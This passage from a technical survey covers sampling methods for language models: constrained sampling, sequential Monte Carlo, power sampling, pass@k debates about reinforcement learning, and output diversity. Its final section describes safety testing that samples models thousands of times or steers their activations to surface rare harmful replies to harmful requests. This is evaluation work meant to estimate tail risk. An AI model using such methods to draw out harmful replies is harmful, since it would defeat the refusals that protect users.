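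In the toy model, the first draw is ordinary and passes with probability 0.66. If it is *ax*, the program records *ay* as invalid. The remaining strings, *ax*, *bx* and *by*, have a total probability of 0.70, so the next draw passes with probability 0.66/0.70, or 0.94. Among the draws that pass, *ax* has probability 0.30/0.66 = 0.45, as before. Removing invalid strings scales up all the others equally, so it never changes the relative frequencies of the valid ones. ASAp lacks this property because it avoids a forbidden token mid-text and continues the same text, whereas CARS discards the text and starts again.

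To compare the methods, Parys and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write chemical formulas for new molecules of a given type and translate questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. A grammar defined the valid outputs for each task.

| Method | Samples for 100 molecules | Molecules accepted by chemistry software | Samples per SQL query | Correct SQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 100 | 70% | 1.00 | 52.5% |
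| Rejection sampling | 793 | 85% | 2.06 | 57.6% |
| CARS | 183 | 87% | 1.11 | 57.8% |

Rejection sampling and CARS draw from the same distribution, so their similar quality is expected. They differ in how much computation they need. The lower scores for blocking show that sampling outputs at the wrong frequencies can matter even to someone who needs only one. A grammar doesn't rule out every impossible molecule or wrong query, so quality also depends on the model's own probabilities, which blocking distorts.

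In a third task, the models wrote XML files for testing other software. CARS needed 440 samples to produce 100 valid files, while plain rejection sampling hadn't produced 100 after 2,000 samples.

CARS works best when mistakes show up early and a program can detect them from the prefix alone. It struggles with later mistakes. For example, if a text must have a certain token at position 20, almost any 19 tokens can come before it, so each failure rules out only one of an enormous number of prefixes. A required rhyme in the last line causes the same problem. In one test, which required files of SQL commands, CARS didn't reach 100 valid samples within the limit for any model.

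### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial texts, called particles, in parallel and shifts computation from the unpromising ones to the promising ones. To do this, it needs a score for each particle that roughly estimates the lookahead factor. The scores can come from a hand-written rule or a trained network.

The program starts with M empty particles of equal weight. At each step, the model adds a token to every particle, and the program multiplies the particle's weight by its new score divided by its old one. When the weights have become very unequal, the program resamples by drawing M particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and then makes the weights equal again. Particles with low weights therefore tend to be replaced by copies of those with high weights. For a finished text, the program replaces the last score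 with the real condition, which is 1 if the text meets it and 0 otherwise. It then picks an output with probability proportional to the final weights.

With 1,000 particles, about 600 toy strings start with *a* and 400 with *b*. If the scores are the true lookahead factors, 0.5 and 0.9, the total weights are 300 and 360, and resampling leaves about 455 particles with *a* and 545 with *b*. About half of the 455 continue with *x*, and their weights double because the score rises from 0.5 to 1. The weights of those that end in *y* drop to zero, so the total for *a* stays at about 455. The total for *b* also stays at about 545, so the final proportions are 0.45 and 0.55.

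With enough particles, this result holds even when the scores are poor, provided that every partial text that could still succeed gets a nonzero score. Each score enters once as a multiplier and once as a divisor, so the scores cancel and only the final condition remains. If every score were 1, the method would be rejection sampling on 1,000 texts at once. Good scores reduce the number of particles needed.

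Resampling also reduces variety. Drawing eight particles at random from eight with equal weights leaves about five different ones on average, and unequal weights leave fewer. After a dozen or so rounds, all eight will typically descend from a single early particle and share its opening, which was selected when the scores were based on little information. Anyone who treats the eight as independent samples will underestimate the variety of valid texts. Resampling only when the weights are very unequal slows this loss of variety but doesn't prevent it, so someone who needs independent samples has to run the whole procedure several times.

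McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, applied the method to small models so that they would produce particular constructions for language learners to practise, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". While the text was incomplete, a score that took little compute rewarded the appearance of "enjoy". Once the text was finished, a parser checked the whole construction. Qwen 2 0.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone, used the right construction 58% of the time with one particle and 98% with eight. Llama 3.3 70B had reached 96% in earlier work by another group.

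A harder test asked Llama 3.1 8B for up to six constructions in one reply. The table shows the share of constructions that appeared.

| Particles | One construction | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 48.0% | 38.2% |
| 4 | 79.8% | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| 8 | 82.5% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| 32 | 86.6% | 74.3% | 68.2% |

The replies were rated slightly less appropriate with 32 particles (3.94) than with one (4.12). In the easier test, using 32 particles also slowed Llama 3.1 8B to 60 words per minute, below the 70 to 90 that a learner reads.

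These figures measure compliance. McCurdy and colleagues always returned the particle with the highest weight, so the replies aren't a random sample from the conditional distribution and can't be used to judge how close the method comes to it. Parys and colleagues compare methods more directly. A version of sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles got 56.7% of their SQL queries right and CARS got 57.8%, a difference within the normal variation between runs, but sequential Monte Carlo took about nine times as many samples. However, they chose tasks that suit CARS, and they acknowledge that approximate methods may be more practical when a condition takes effect late.

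### Infilling

Infilling means writing the missing part of a text when the words on both sides are fixed, as when a programmer asks for code in the middle of a file. The text before the gap is an ordinary prefix. The text after it, the suffix, is a condition on the future:

P(gap | prefix, suffix) ∝ P(gap | prefix) × P(suffix | prefix + gap)

The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side still has to be rescaled. With the toy model, filling the gap in "_*x*" is the same problem as writing a string that ends in *x*, so the probabilities are again 0.45 for *a* and 0.55 for *b*.

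The model can compute both factors for any one candidate by processing the whole text once. If the gap is a single token, a program can try the entire vocabulary and sample exactly, but a gap of ten tokens has about 10⁵⁰ candidates, which is too many to try. Rejection sampling is rarely practical either, because it keeps only the attempts in which the model reproduces the suffix word for word. Even if the model gave each of 20 suffix tokens a probability of 0.5, only about one attempt in a million would succeed. A program can instead draw a few hundred candidates for the gap and choose among them in proportion to the probability of the suffix after each one, but this works only if some of them happen to lead plausibly into the suffix.

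Pachet and Roy show that the fixed-length problem from their proof is a special case of exact infilling with a fixed left-to-right model. Practical systems avoid the difficulty by using a model trained to infill. A common method is to cut each training document into a beginning, a middle and an end, put the middle last, and mark the joins with special tokens. The model then has the text on both sides of the gap in its context before it generates the middle, and it learns to stop where the middle meets the end.

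Retraining the model this way makes the suffix part of the prefix, so sampling is exact again and takes no more compute than usual. But it is exact only for the retrained model's distribution, which may not match the distribution the original model implies for the gap. Pachet and Roy therefore describe such systems as a change of model rather than a way of conditioning the original.

A model can also be allowed to write in any order. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies models that can insert each new token anywhere in the text. Such a model can write two primes first and then insert their product in front of them, which a left-to-right model can't do without hidden text. If secure cryptography is possible, some distributions are easy to sample by insertion but hard to sample in any fixed order. Under a stronger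 assumption, some distributions are easy for an ordinary program to sample but hard to sample by insertion.

Diffusion language models start with every unknown position blank and fill in the blanks over several steps, so the known text can be anywhere. Within one step, the model predicts each blank independently of the others, which makes the lookahead sum manageable for conditions that a program with a fixed, limited memory can check. Dang and Ermon use this to sample exactly at each step, but they note that sampling exactly from the model's distribution over finished texts remains intractable. In a test of calling software functions in the right format, their method raised the accuracy of the diffusion model Dream-7B from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling.

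## Sampling more of what the model already finds likely

The lookahead problem also arises without a condition, when a developer only wants a model to produce its likelier texts more often. Developers usually do this by lowering the temperature, but in the toy model that made the most likely string rarer. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts avoids this, and some researchers argue that it improves answers about as much as reinforcement learning does, without any training.

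### The power distribution

The power distribution raises each whole text's probability to a power α above one and rescales the results to sum to one:

π(text) = P(text)ᵅ / Z

Here Z is the sum of P(text)ᵅ over all possible texts. In the toy model with α = 2, the squared probabilities are 0.09 for *ax* and *ay*, 0.1296 for *bx* and 0.0016 for *by*. Dividing by their total of 0.3112 gives *bx* a probability of 0.42 and *ax* 0.29. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 instead gives *bx* 0.30 and *ax* 0.35, and the gap between the two methods widens with stronger sharpening.

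| Sampling | ax | ay | bx | by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.360 | 0.040 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.304 | 0.004 |
| Power 2 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.416 | 0.005 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.165 | 0.000 |
| Power 4 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.509 | 0.000 |

The two methods differ in whether they add or square first, as Karan and Du (2025) explain in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Temperature adds up the probabilities of everything that can follow a token, then squares the total, which gives *a* a weight of (0.30 + 0.30)² = 0.36 and *b* a weight of 0.40² = 0.16. The power distribution squares each complete text's probability, then adds, which gives *a* 0.30² + 0.30² = 0.18 and *b* 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.13. The advantage of *a* shrinks because its probability is split between two strings, while *b* leads mostly to one. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*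 (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) shows that the two methods' distributions can be arbitrarily far apart in total variation distance, even for texts of two tokens.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gives the exact next-token rule for the power distribution. A token's weight is its probability raised to the power α, as with temperature, multiplied by the sum of P(continuation)ᵅ over all possible continuations. In the toy model, this sum is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after *a* and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after *b*. In general, the sum is as hard to compute as the lookahead factor.

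### Sampling by repeated revision

Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, an old method that needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities, so Z cancels. Their program works as follows:

1. It extends the text by a block of up to 192 tokens, which it samples from the model at temperature 1/α.
2. It picks a random position in the text so far, deletes everything from there on and samples a new ending.
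3. It accepts the new version with probability R, or always if R is above one. Otherwise it keeps the old version.
4. After ten such revisions it adds the next block, and it continues until the text is complete.

The acceptance ratio is

R = [P(new)ᵅ / P(old)ᵅ] × [q(old) / q(new)]

where q is the probability of proposing that version. The second fraction corrects for the fact that the program proposes some versions more often than others. Suppose the current toy string is *ax*, α is 2, and the program rewrites the whole string as *bx*. The first fraction is 0.36² / 0.30² = 1.44 and the second is 0.346 / 0.304 = 1.14, so R is 1.64 and the program always accepts. It accepts the reverse change only 61% of the time. After enough revisions, this difference brings the frequencies of *bx* and *ax* to 0.416 and 0.289.

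Nothing guarantees that ten revisions per block are enough, and even ten make the method generate about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an answer of typical length.

Karan and Du compared sampling at α = 4 with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table shows the share of correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open base model.

| Test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
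|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on two tests and beat it on the third. Its answers also stayed more varied, so with several attempts per problem it solved more of MATH500 than the trained model did. But lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, was enough to gain 19.4 points on MATH500, compared with 25.2 for power sampling.

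Gains over plain sampling also depend on the test set-up. For plain sampling from Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, Karan and Du measured 32.9%, while Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured 64.0% in *Power-SMC* (2026). Their method replaces Metropolis-Hastings revisions with sequential Monte Carlo. On MATH500, it scored 71.5% and took 1.6 times as long as plain sampling, while Metropolis-Hastings scored 70.6% and took 28 times as long.

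### Whether the samplers reach their target

A sampler that revises a solution by cutting it at a random point and regenerating the rest can get stuck on one method. If a 1,000-token solution commits to a method at token 20, only 2% of random cuts fall early enough to change it. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just jumped, which suggests a real choice between continuations. When they regenerated endings from such points, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% from points with the smallest jumps. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.9% on MATH500 with their sampler, compared with 67.4% with random cuts.

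In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a bias in the original program. A revision that ends early shortens the text, and later revisions regenerate only up to the new length, so the text can never grow back within that stage. As a result, even unlimited revisions would not produce samples from the target distribution. They corrected this and ran several copies of the program at different powers, swapping texts between them. Copies with lower powers explore more freely, and a swap always goes through if it gives the copy with the higher power the more likely text.

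Talwar and colleagues argue that none of the samplers they examined reaches the power distribution on a realistic budget. Two long passages often differ by tens of nats in log-probability, so at high α Metropolis-Hastings accepts nearly every change that makes the text more likely and rejects nearly all others. *Scalable Power Sampling* estimates its factor from sampled continuations. At α = 4, a continuation that is 10 nats more likely than another gets e³⁰ (about 10¹³) times the weight, so the most likely continuation determines the estimate. Particle collapse causes a similar problem in Power-SMC, where 64 particles ended up with six distinct prefixes among them.

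If these programs mostly search for likely text, a simpler search should do nearly as well. Talwar and colleagues tested two such searches. One draws 16 texts at low temperature and returns the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The other generates 16 texts in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. They also trained models directly towards the power distribution by rewarding texts for their log-probability under the original model. The table shows the MATH500 scores.

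| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Likeliest of 16 | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Keep and copy the likeliest | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Training towards the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

On the base model, keeping and copying the most likely texts gave 6.9 of the 7.5 points that Power-SMC gained over low temperature. The trained version of Qwen2.5-7B Instruct scored highest on both MATH500 and GPQA, with 41.0% on GPQA against 35.1% for low temperature. But training helped Phi-3.5-mini less than either Power-SMC or the copying method did, and it made the base model's answers too short to be useful. A closer match to the power distribution therefore doesn't reliably give better answers.

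Other comparisons are more favourable to power sampling. Zhou and colleagues gave best-of-n, again choosing by average log-probability, the same token budget as their improved sampler, which won 11 of 12 comparisons. Theodoropoulos and colleagues compared their swapping copies with the same number of independent copies, from which they took the most likely text. Swapping added 1.3 to 2.6 points on three tests. These results show that a good sampler can beat simple selection, but they don't show that the power distribution is the reason. Zhou and colleagues' sampler also found higher-probability texts than the other samplers they plotted, as a better search would.

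### When the likeliest text is a bad one

As α grows, the power distribution concentrates on the model's single most likely text, or mode. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found this text by exact search, which is feasible because a program can abandon any partial text that is already less likely than the best complete one. For LLaMA-7B, an early open base model, the most likely response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the shares were 16% and 7.7%. Stahlberg and Byrne had reported the same problem in translation models in 2019.

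Even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode, or most likely output. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts. Suppose one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten equally common faulty outputs, such as an empty page. Each faulty output then has a probability of 10⁻¹³, while each good abstract has a probability of only about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The most likely output is therefore a faulty one, even though plain sampling would produce one only once in a trillion tries.

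The power distribution fails here even with α as small as 2. The ten faulty outputs have a total weight of 10 × 10⁻²⁶ = 10⁻²⁵, and all the good abstracts together have 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. An exact sampler would return a faulty output more than 99.99% of the time. This example is extreme, but it helps explain the collapse that Talwar and colleagues saw. Every extra token lowers a text's probability, so exact sharpening favours short texts. The approximate samplers avoided the collapse because they didn't converge.

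Fixing the length of the text can remove this kind of fault. Yoshida and colleagues found that, in a translation model and a story model, the most likely text of a given length was nearly always fluent if that length allowed a complete sentence. The search took too much computation for texts longer than 12 tokens.

Sharpening can also harm methods that combine several answers, such as a majority vote. Suppose three solutions with probability 0.2 each lead to the right answer, and one with probability 0.3 leads to a wrong answer. Without sharpening, the right answer has a total probability of 0.6 and the wrong answer 0.3. At α = 4, the right answer has a weight of 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048 and the wrong answer 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so the wrong answer becomes more likely.

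Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, tested this on three models and three benchmarks. They drew eight ordinary samples per problem and reweighted them as the power distribution would. Scores fell in seven of the nine cases. The largest drop was 18.5 points, from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% from a single ordinary sample. In one case they examined closely, the total weight on correct solutions rose, but the weight on the top wrong answer rose more. Reweighting eight samples is a rough substitute for drawing new ones from the power distribution, because with so few samples a single likely text can get most of the weight.

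### Borrowing a trained model's tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on MATH-500 and on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On MATH-500, it beat ordinary sampling by 2.35 to 3.50 points across three base models. These gains are much smaller than Karan and Du's, partly because the baseline already used a temperature of 0.6. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. The evidence on such problems is mixed, however, because Zhou and colleagues found that the original sampler beat low temperature by one to three points on AIME 2026.

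Zhang and colleagues then looked for what reinforcement learning adds that sharpening doesn't. They took Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained on mathematics problems, and ran both on the same prefix at every step. If the two models had the same most likely next token, the program sampled from the base model. Otherwise, it used the trained model's most likely token. The program generated 16 responses to each of 120 AIME problems.

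| Method | Correct responses (pass@1) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same start, base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The program took about 4% of tokens from the trained model but recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

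The borrowed tokens affect more of the response than the 4% they make up, because each one becomes part of the prefix and changes the probabilities of everything the base model writes after it. Similarly, in the toy model, starting with *b* instead of *a* makes *x* more likely. With the borrowed tokens, responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504.

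All 1,920 responses with borrowed tokens began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no further help, recovered 35% of the gain. If a prefix is evidence about where a text comes from, this opening may point towards sources that reason at length. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

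The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own top token at the same kind of position added only 1.5 points, so most of the gain came from the trained model's choice of tokens. Those choices were hard to imitate with a rule. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, but forcing "Wait" after certain section headings lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues examined successful responses and found that three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

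Borrowing tokens also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems at least once (pass@256), compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Only the lead over the trained model is statistically significant. A mixture that took 92% of its responses entirely from the trained model and the rest entirely from the base model had the same pass@1 but solved only 61.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, so the advantage comes from combining the models within a response. These comparisons give each method the same number of attempts, but borrowing requires running both models for every token.

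The models in the study had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the "Alright" test covered only the 4-billion-parameter model. A single opening word may have less effect on much larger models, especially if they already begin their solutions in a consistent way.

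## What repeated sampling can find

Drawing many samples from the same prompt can turn up things a model rarely does, such as solving a hard problem or answering a request that it nearly always refuses. If an output has probability p, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of getting it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

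In the toy model, *by* has probability 0.04. Ten draws include it 34% of the time, and it takes 17 draws to have an even chance of seeing it. Rarer outputs need many more:

| Probability per draw | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

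### Measuring success over many attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. It began as a measure for code generation, and *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) used it to study repeated sampling more generally. Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which sample is correct, so it is an upper limit on the accuracy of any method that chooses one of the samples.

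Drawing exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate. The usual remedy is to draw a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and compute the chance that k samples picked from the n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if 2 of 10 samples are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no correct sample, so the pass@3 estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the earlier formula gives 0.49. Unlike the unbiased estimator above, that method underestimates pass@k on average.

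Average pass@k over a benchmark also rises more slowly with k than the single-problem formula suggests. Suppose a model solves half the problems on 50% of draws and the other half on 0.1% of draws, for an average success rate of about 25%. If every problem had that average rate, pass@10 would be 94%, but here it is 50%. It reaches 55% at k = 100 and 82% at k = 1,000. The model solves nearly all the easy problems within a few draws, so almost all later gains come from the hard ones.

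### Does reinforcement learning add solutions?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers raises pass@1, but researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems that the original could not. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training and found that the original models overtook the trained ones at large k. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems that were not in its training set.

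| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With 1,024 samples per problem on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Another version trained from it solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes existing solutions more frequent but loses some rare ones. But some of the differences are small. They also compared six training algorithms on the problems in the table, and models trained with three of them scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256.

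The 2026 evidence is divided. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write program specifications. With 256 samples, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on examples, so this is not a comparison with a base model. In a controlled study, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the pretrained model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, while the RL-trained model solved them reliably within 16.

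By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those scores equal 20/30 and 19/30, so the drop may be a single problem. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) offers stronger evidence from a test that gave models 192 attempts at 50 hard problems and required valid reasoning as well as the right answer. With its thinking mode off, the model solved 16% before training and 52% after. But the untrained model solved 50% with thinking on, so most of the apparently new solutions were already available through a different prompt format.

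Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of samples. Almost nothing can meet that definition under plain sampling, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens a non-zero probability, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The practical question is what a model can find within a feasible number of samples.

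Making a model more reliable at skills it already has can greatly increase its chance of producing a long solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that long solutions are rare because the success rates of their steps multiply. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Training on shorter problems could produce that improvement without teaching the model any new kind of step.

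Training also needs some successes. With the group-based method described earlier, the model learns nothing from a group with no correct answer. In groups of eight, a problem the model solves 0.5% of the time yields a success in only 4% of groups, compared with 57% for a problem it solves 10% of the time. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) found that training taught Qwen3-8B only 6 of 32 physical mechanisms it had previously got right less than 0.5% of the time, but all 10 it had got right more than 10% of the time. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) likewise found, in a small artificial world, that the expected number of groups with a success determined whether training discovered a new action or reinforced existing behavior.

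This would explain much of the disagreement. Training can make a solution likely enough to find by sampling if it produces enough successes along the way, but it can also make other solutions rarer. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) observed both effects in the same runs. Some unsolved problems became solvable, but as training went on, problems the model could no longer solve offset more and more of that gain.

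### When the model can guess the answer

Comparisons at large k are hard to interpret when a wrong argument can end in the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, but 1,024 such guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Guessing can therefore make a weak model appear to match a stronger one. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the advantage from reinforcement learning on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128, which the paper attributes to the small range of answers. On a programming test, where guessing rarely works, the advantage was still 5 points at k = 128.

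Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was just guessing. They removed the AIME problems that it sometimes answered correctly without reasoning, which left 18 of 30, and the curves looked much the same. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. Leaving out one unclear case, five of six problems had at least one valid solution. The base model also caught up on programming problems. So guessing probably doesn't explain their main finding, although the hand-checked sample is very small.

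### Why extra samples can add so little

More samples help only if they differ from the earlier ones. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. The paper covers 14 models and traces low diversity to two faults in the next-token probabilities. A token counts as valid if it can still lead to an acceptable text.

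One fault is order miscalibration, in which a model ranks some invalid tokens above valid ones. To measure it, the researchers took a partly written reply, tried different next tokens, completed each version greedily and had another model judge the result. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the ranking. Any rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens, such as top-p, must therefore either drop valid tokens or let in invalid ones. The losses compound over a long text. If a rule keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of 20 positions, only 12% of the valid texts remain reachable. Larger models did only slightly better.

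In the other fault, shape miscalibration, a few valid tokens get most of the probability. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured it on tasks where they could list every valid answer, such as strings of random digits. They define diversity as e^H / N, where H is the entropy of the valid outputs and N is their number. For example, if all four toy strings are valid, diversity is e^1.22 / 4 = 0.85. Raising the temperature spreads probability over more valid tokens, but also over the many invalid ones.

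The trade-off between validity and diversity can provably be severe even when every valid token ranks above every invalid one. The proof assumes that probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next and that all valid texts have the same length. Under these assumptions, if nearly all outputs must be valid, diversity is at most about 1/2ᵐ, where m is the number of positions with more than one valid token. With ten such positions, the limit is about 0.1%.

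The two faults don't always occur together. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to name a random US state, a rule given only the number of valid tokens at each step achieved full validity and full diversity. The model ranked the tokens correctly, and ordinary filters failed because they cut off the ranking in the wrong place. On random digits, the same rule didn't immediately achieve high diversity.

Training a model to vary its solutions can help repeated sampling find a correct one. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) had Qwen3-4B write five solutions to each programming problem, showing it the earlier ones and asking for a different one each time. They then trained it to produce each solution from the problem alone, without checking whether any were correct. On HumanEval+, a programming test, pass@100 rose from 85.1% to 96.0%, while pass@1 fell from 75.7% to 73.5%. The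 original model reached a pass@100 of 91.0% at its best temperature.

Across three tests, the new model solved 244 of the 600 problems that the original had failed in all 200 attempts. Since the training included no information about which solutions were correct, failing 200 times is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to solve a problem. This weakens claims that reinforcement learning added an ability when the only evidence is that the starting model failed the same problems in a few hundred attempts.

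### Rare harmful outputs

Testing can miss a rare harmful output. If such an output has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. After n samples with no harmful output, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n. For 1,000 samples, the limit is 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 harmful replies in a million requests. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million samples with no harmful output. These limits apply only to the prompts tested and assume that the grader catches every harmful output.

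Small tests can miss harmful replies that appear when a model is sampled many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them with greedy decoding, and at least one harmful reply to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model judged the replies, and its mistakes also accumulate over repeated samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, that error alone would flag 63% of the requests.

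#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, q, in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the change. Each harmful sample x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p is the original model's distribution, and the estimate is the average over all samples. To estimate how often the toy model writes *by*, a tester could sample from a version that writes it 25% of the time. Each *by* would count as 0.04/0.25 = 0.16, and the average would approach 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04, the correct probability.

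Angell and colleagues made harmful replies more common by altering the model's internal activations. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The altered model must be able to produce every kind of harmful reply that the original can. If it rarely produces some of them, the estimate will usually be too low.

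*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies much rarer events, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton drew each prompt token independently from a fixed distribution, and the model always returned its most likely next token, so only the prompt was random. The task was to estimate how often the model would return a particular token. Each estimate could use about 65,000 runs of the model, and Wu and Hilton obtained the true probabilities from 4.3 billion random prompts.

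Wu and Hilton's importance samplers favoured prompts that raised the target token's score. On the largest model, which had only four layers, the better sampler was typically wrong by a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for using the same best guess every time. These factors come from the average squared error of the logarithms. They are somewhat optimistic, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

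Importance sampling also requires finding prompts that trigger the output, which may be impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton therefore tried a method that needs no such prompt. It splits the model's activations on random prompts into two parts and recombines them as if the parts were independent, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 9.

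#### Splitting a rare event into steps

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also works with activations, but breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. If one in ten of the remaining cases passes each of eight successive thresholds, the probability of passing all eight is one in 100 million, and estimating each step takes few samples. Each threshold sets a minimum for the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The program discards the activations that fall below the threshold, copies the rest, changes the copies slightly at random and raises the threshold. It stops when the target token has the highest score, then multiplies the shares that passed each threshold to estimate the event's probability.

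When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on Wu and Hilton's test for the one-layer and four-layer models, and nearly tied with the best on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombining activations did better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also found that the importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Their own method avoided many of these failures, but some of its estimates were still far too low.

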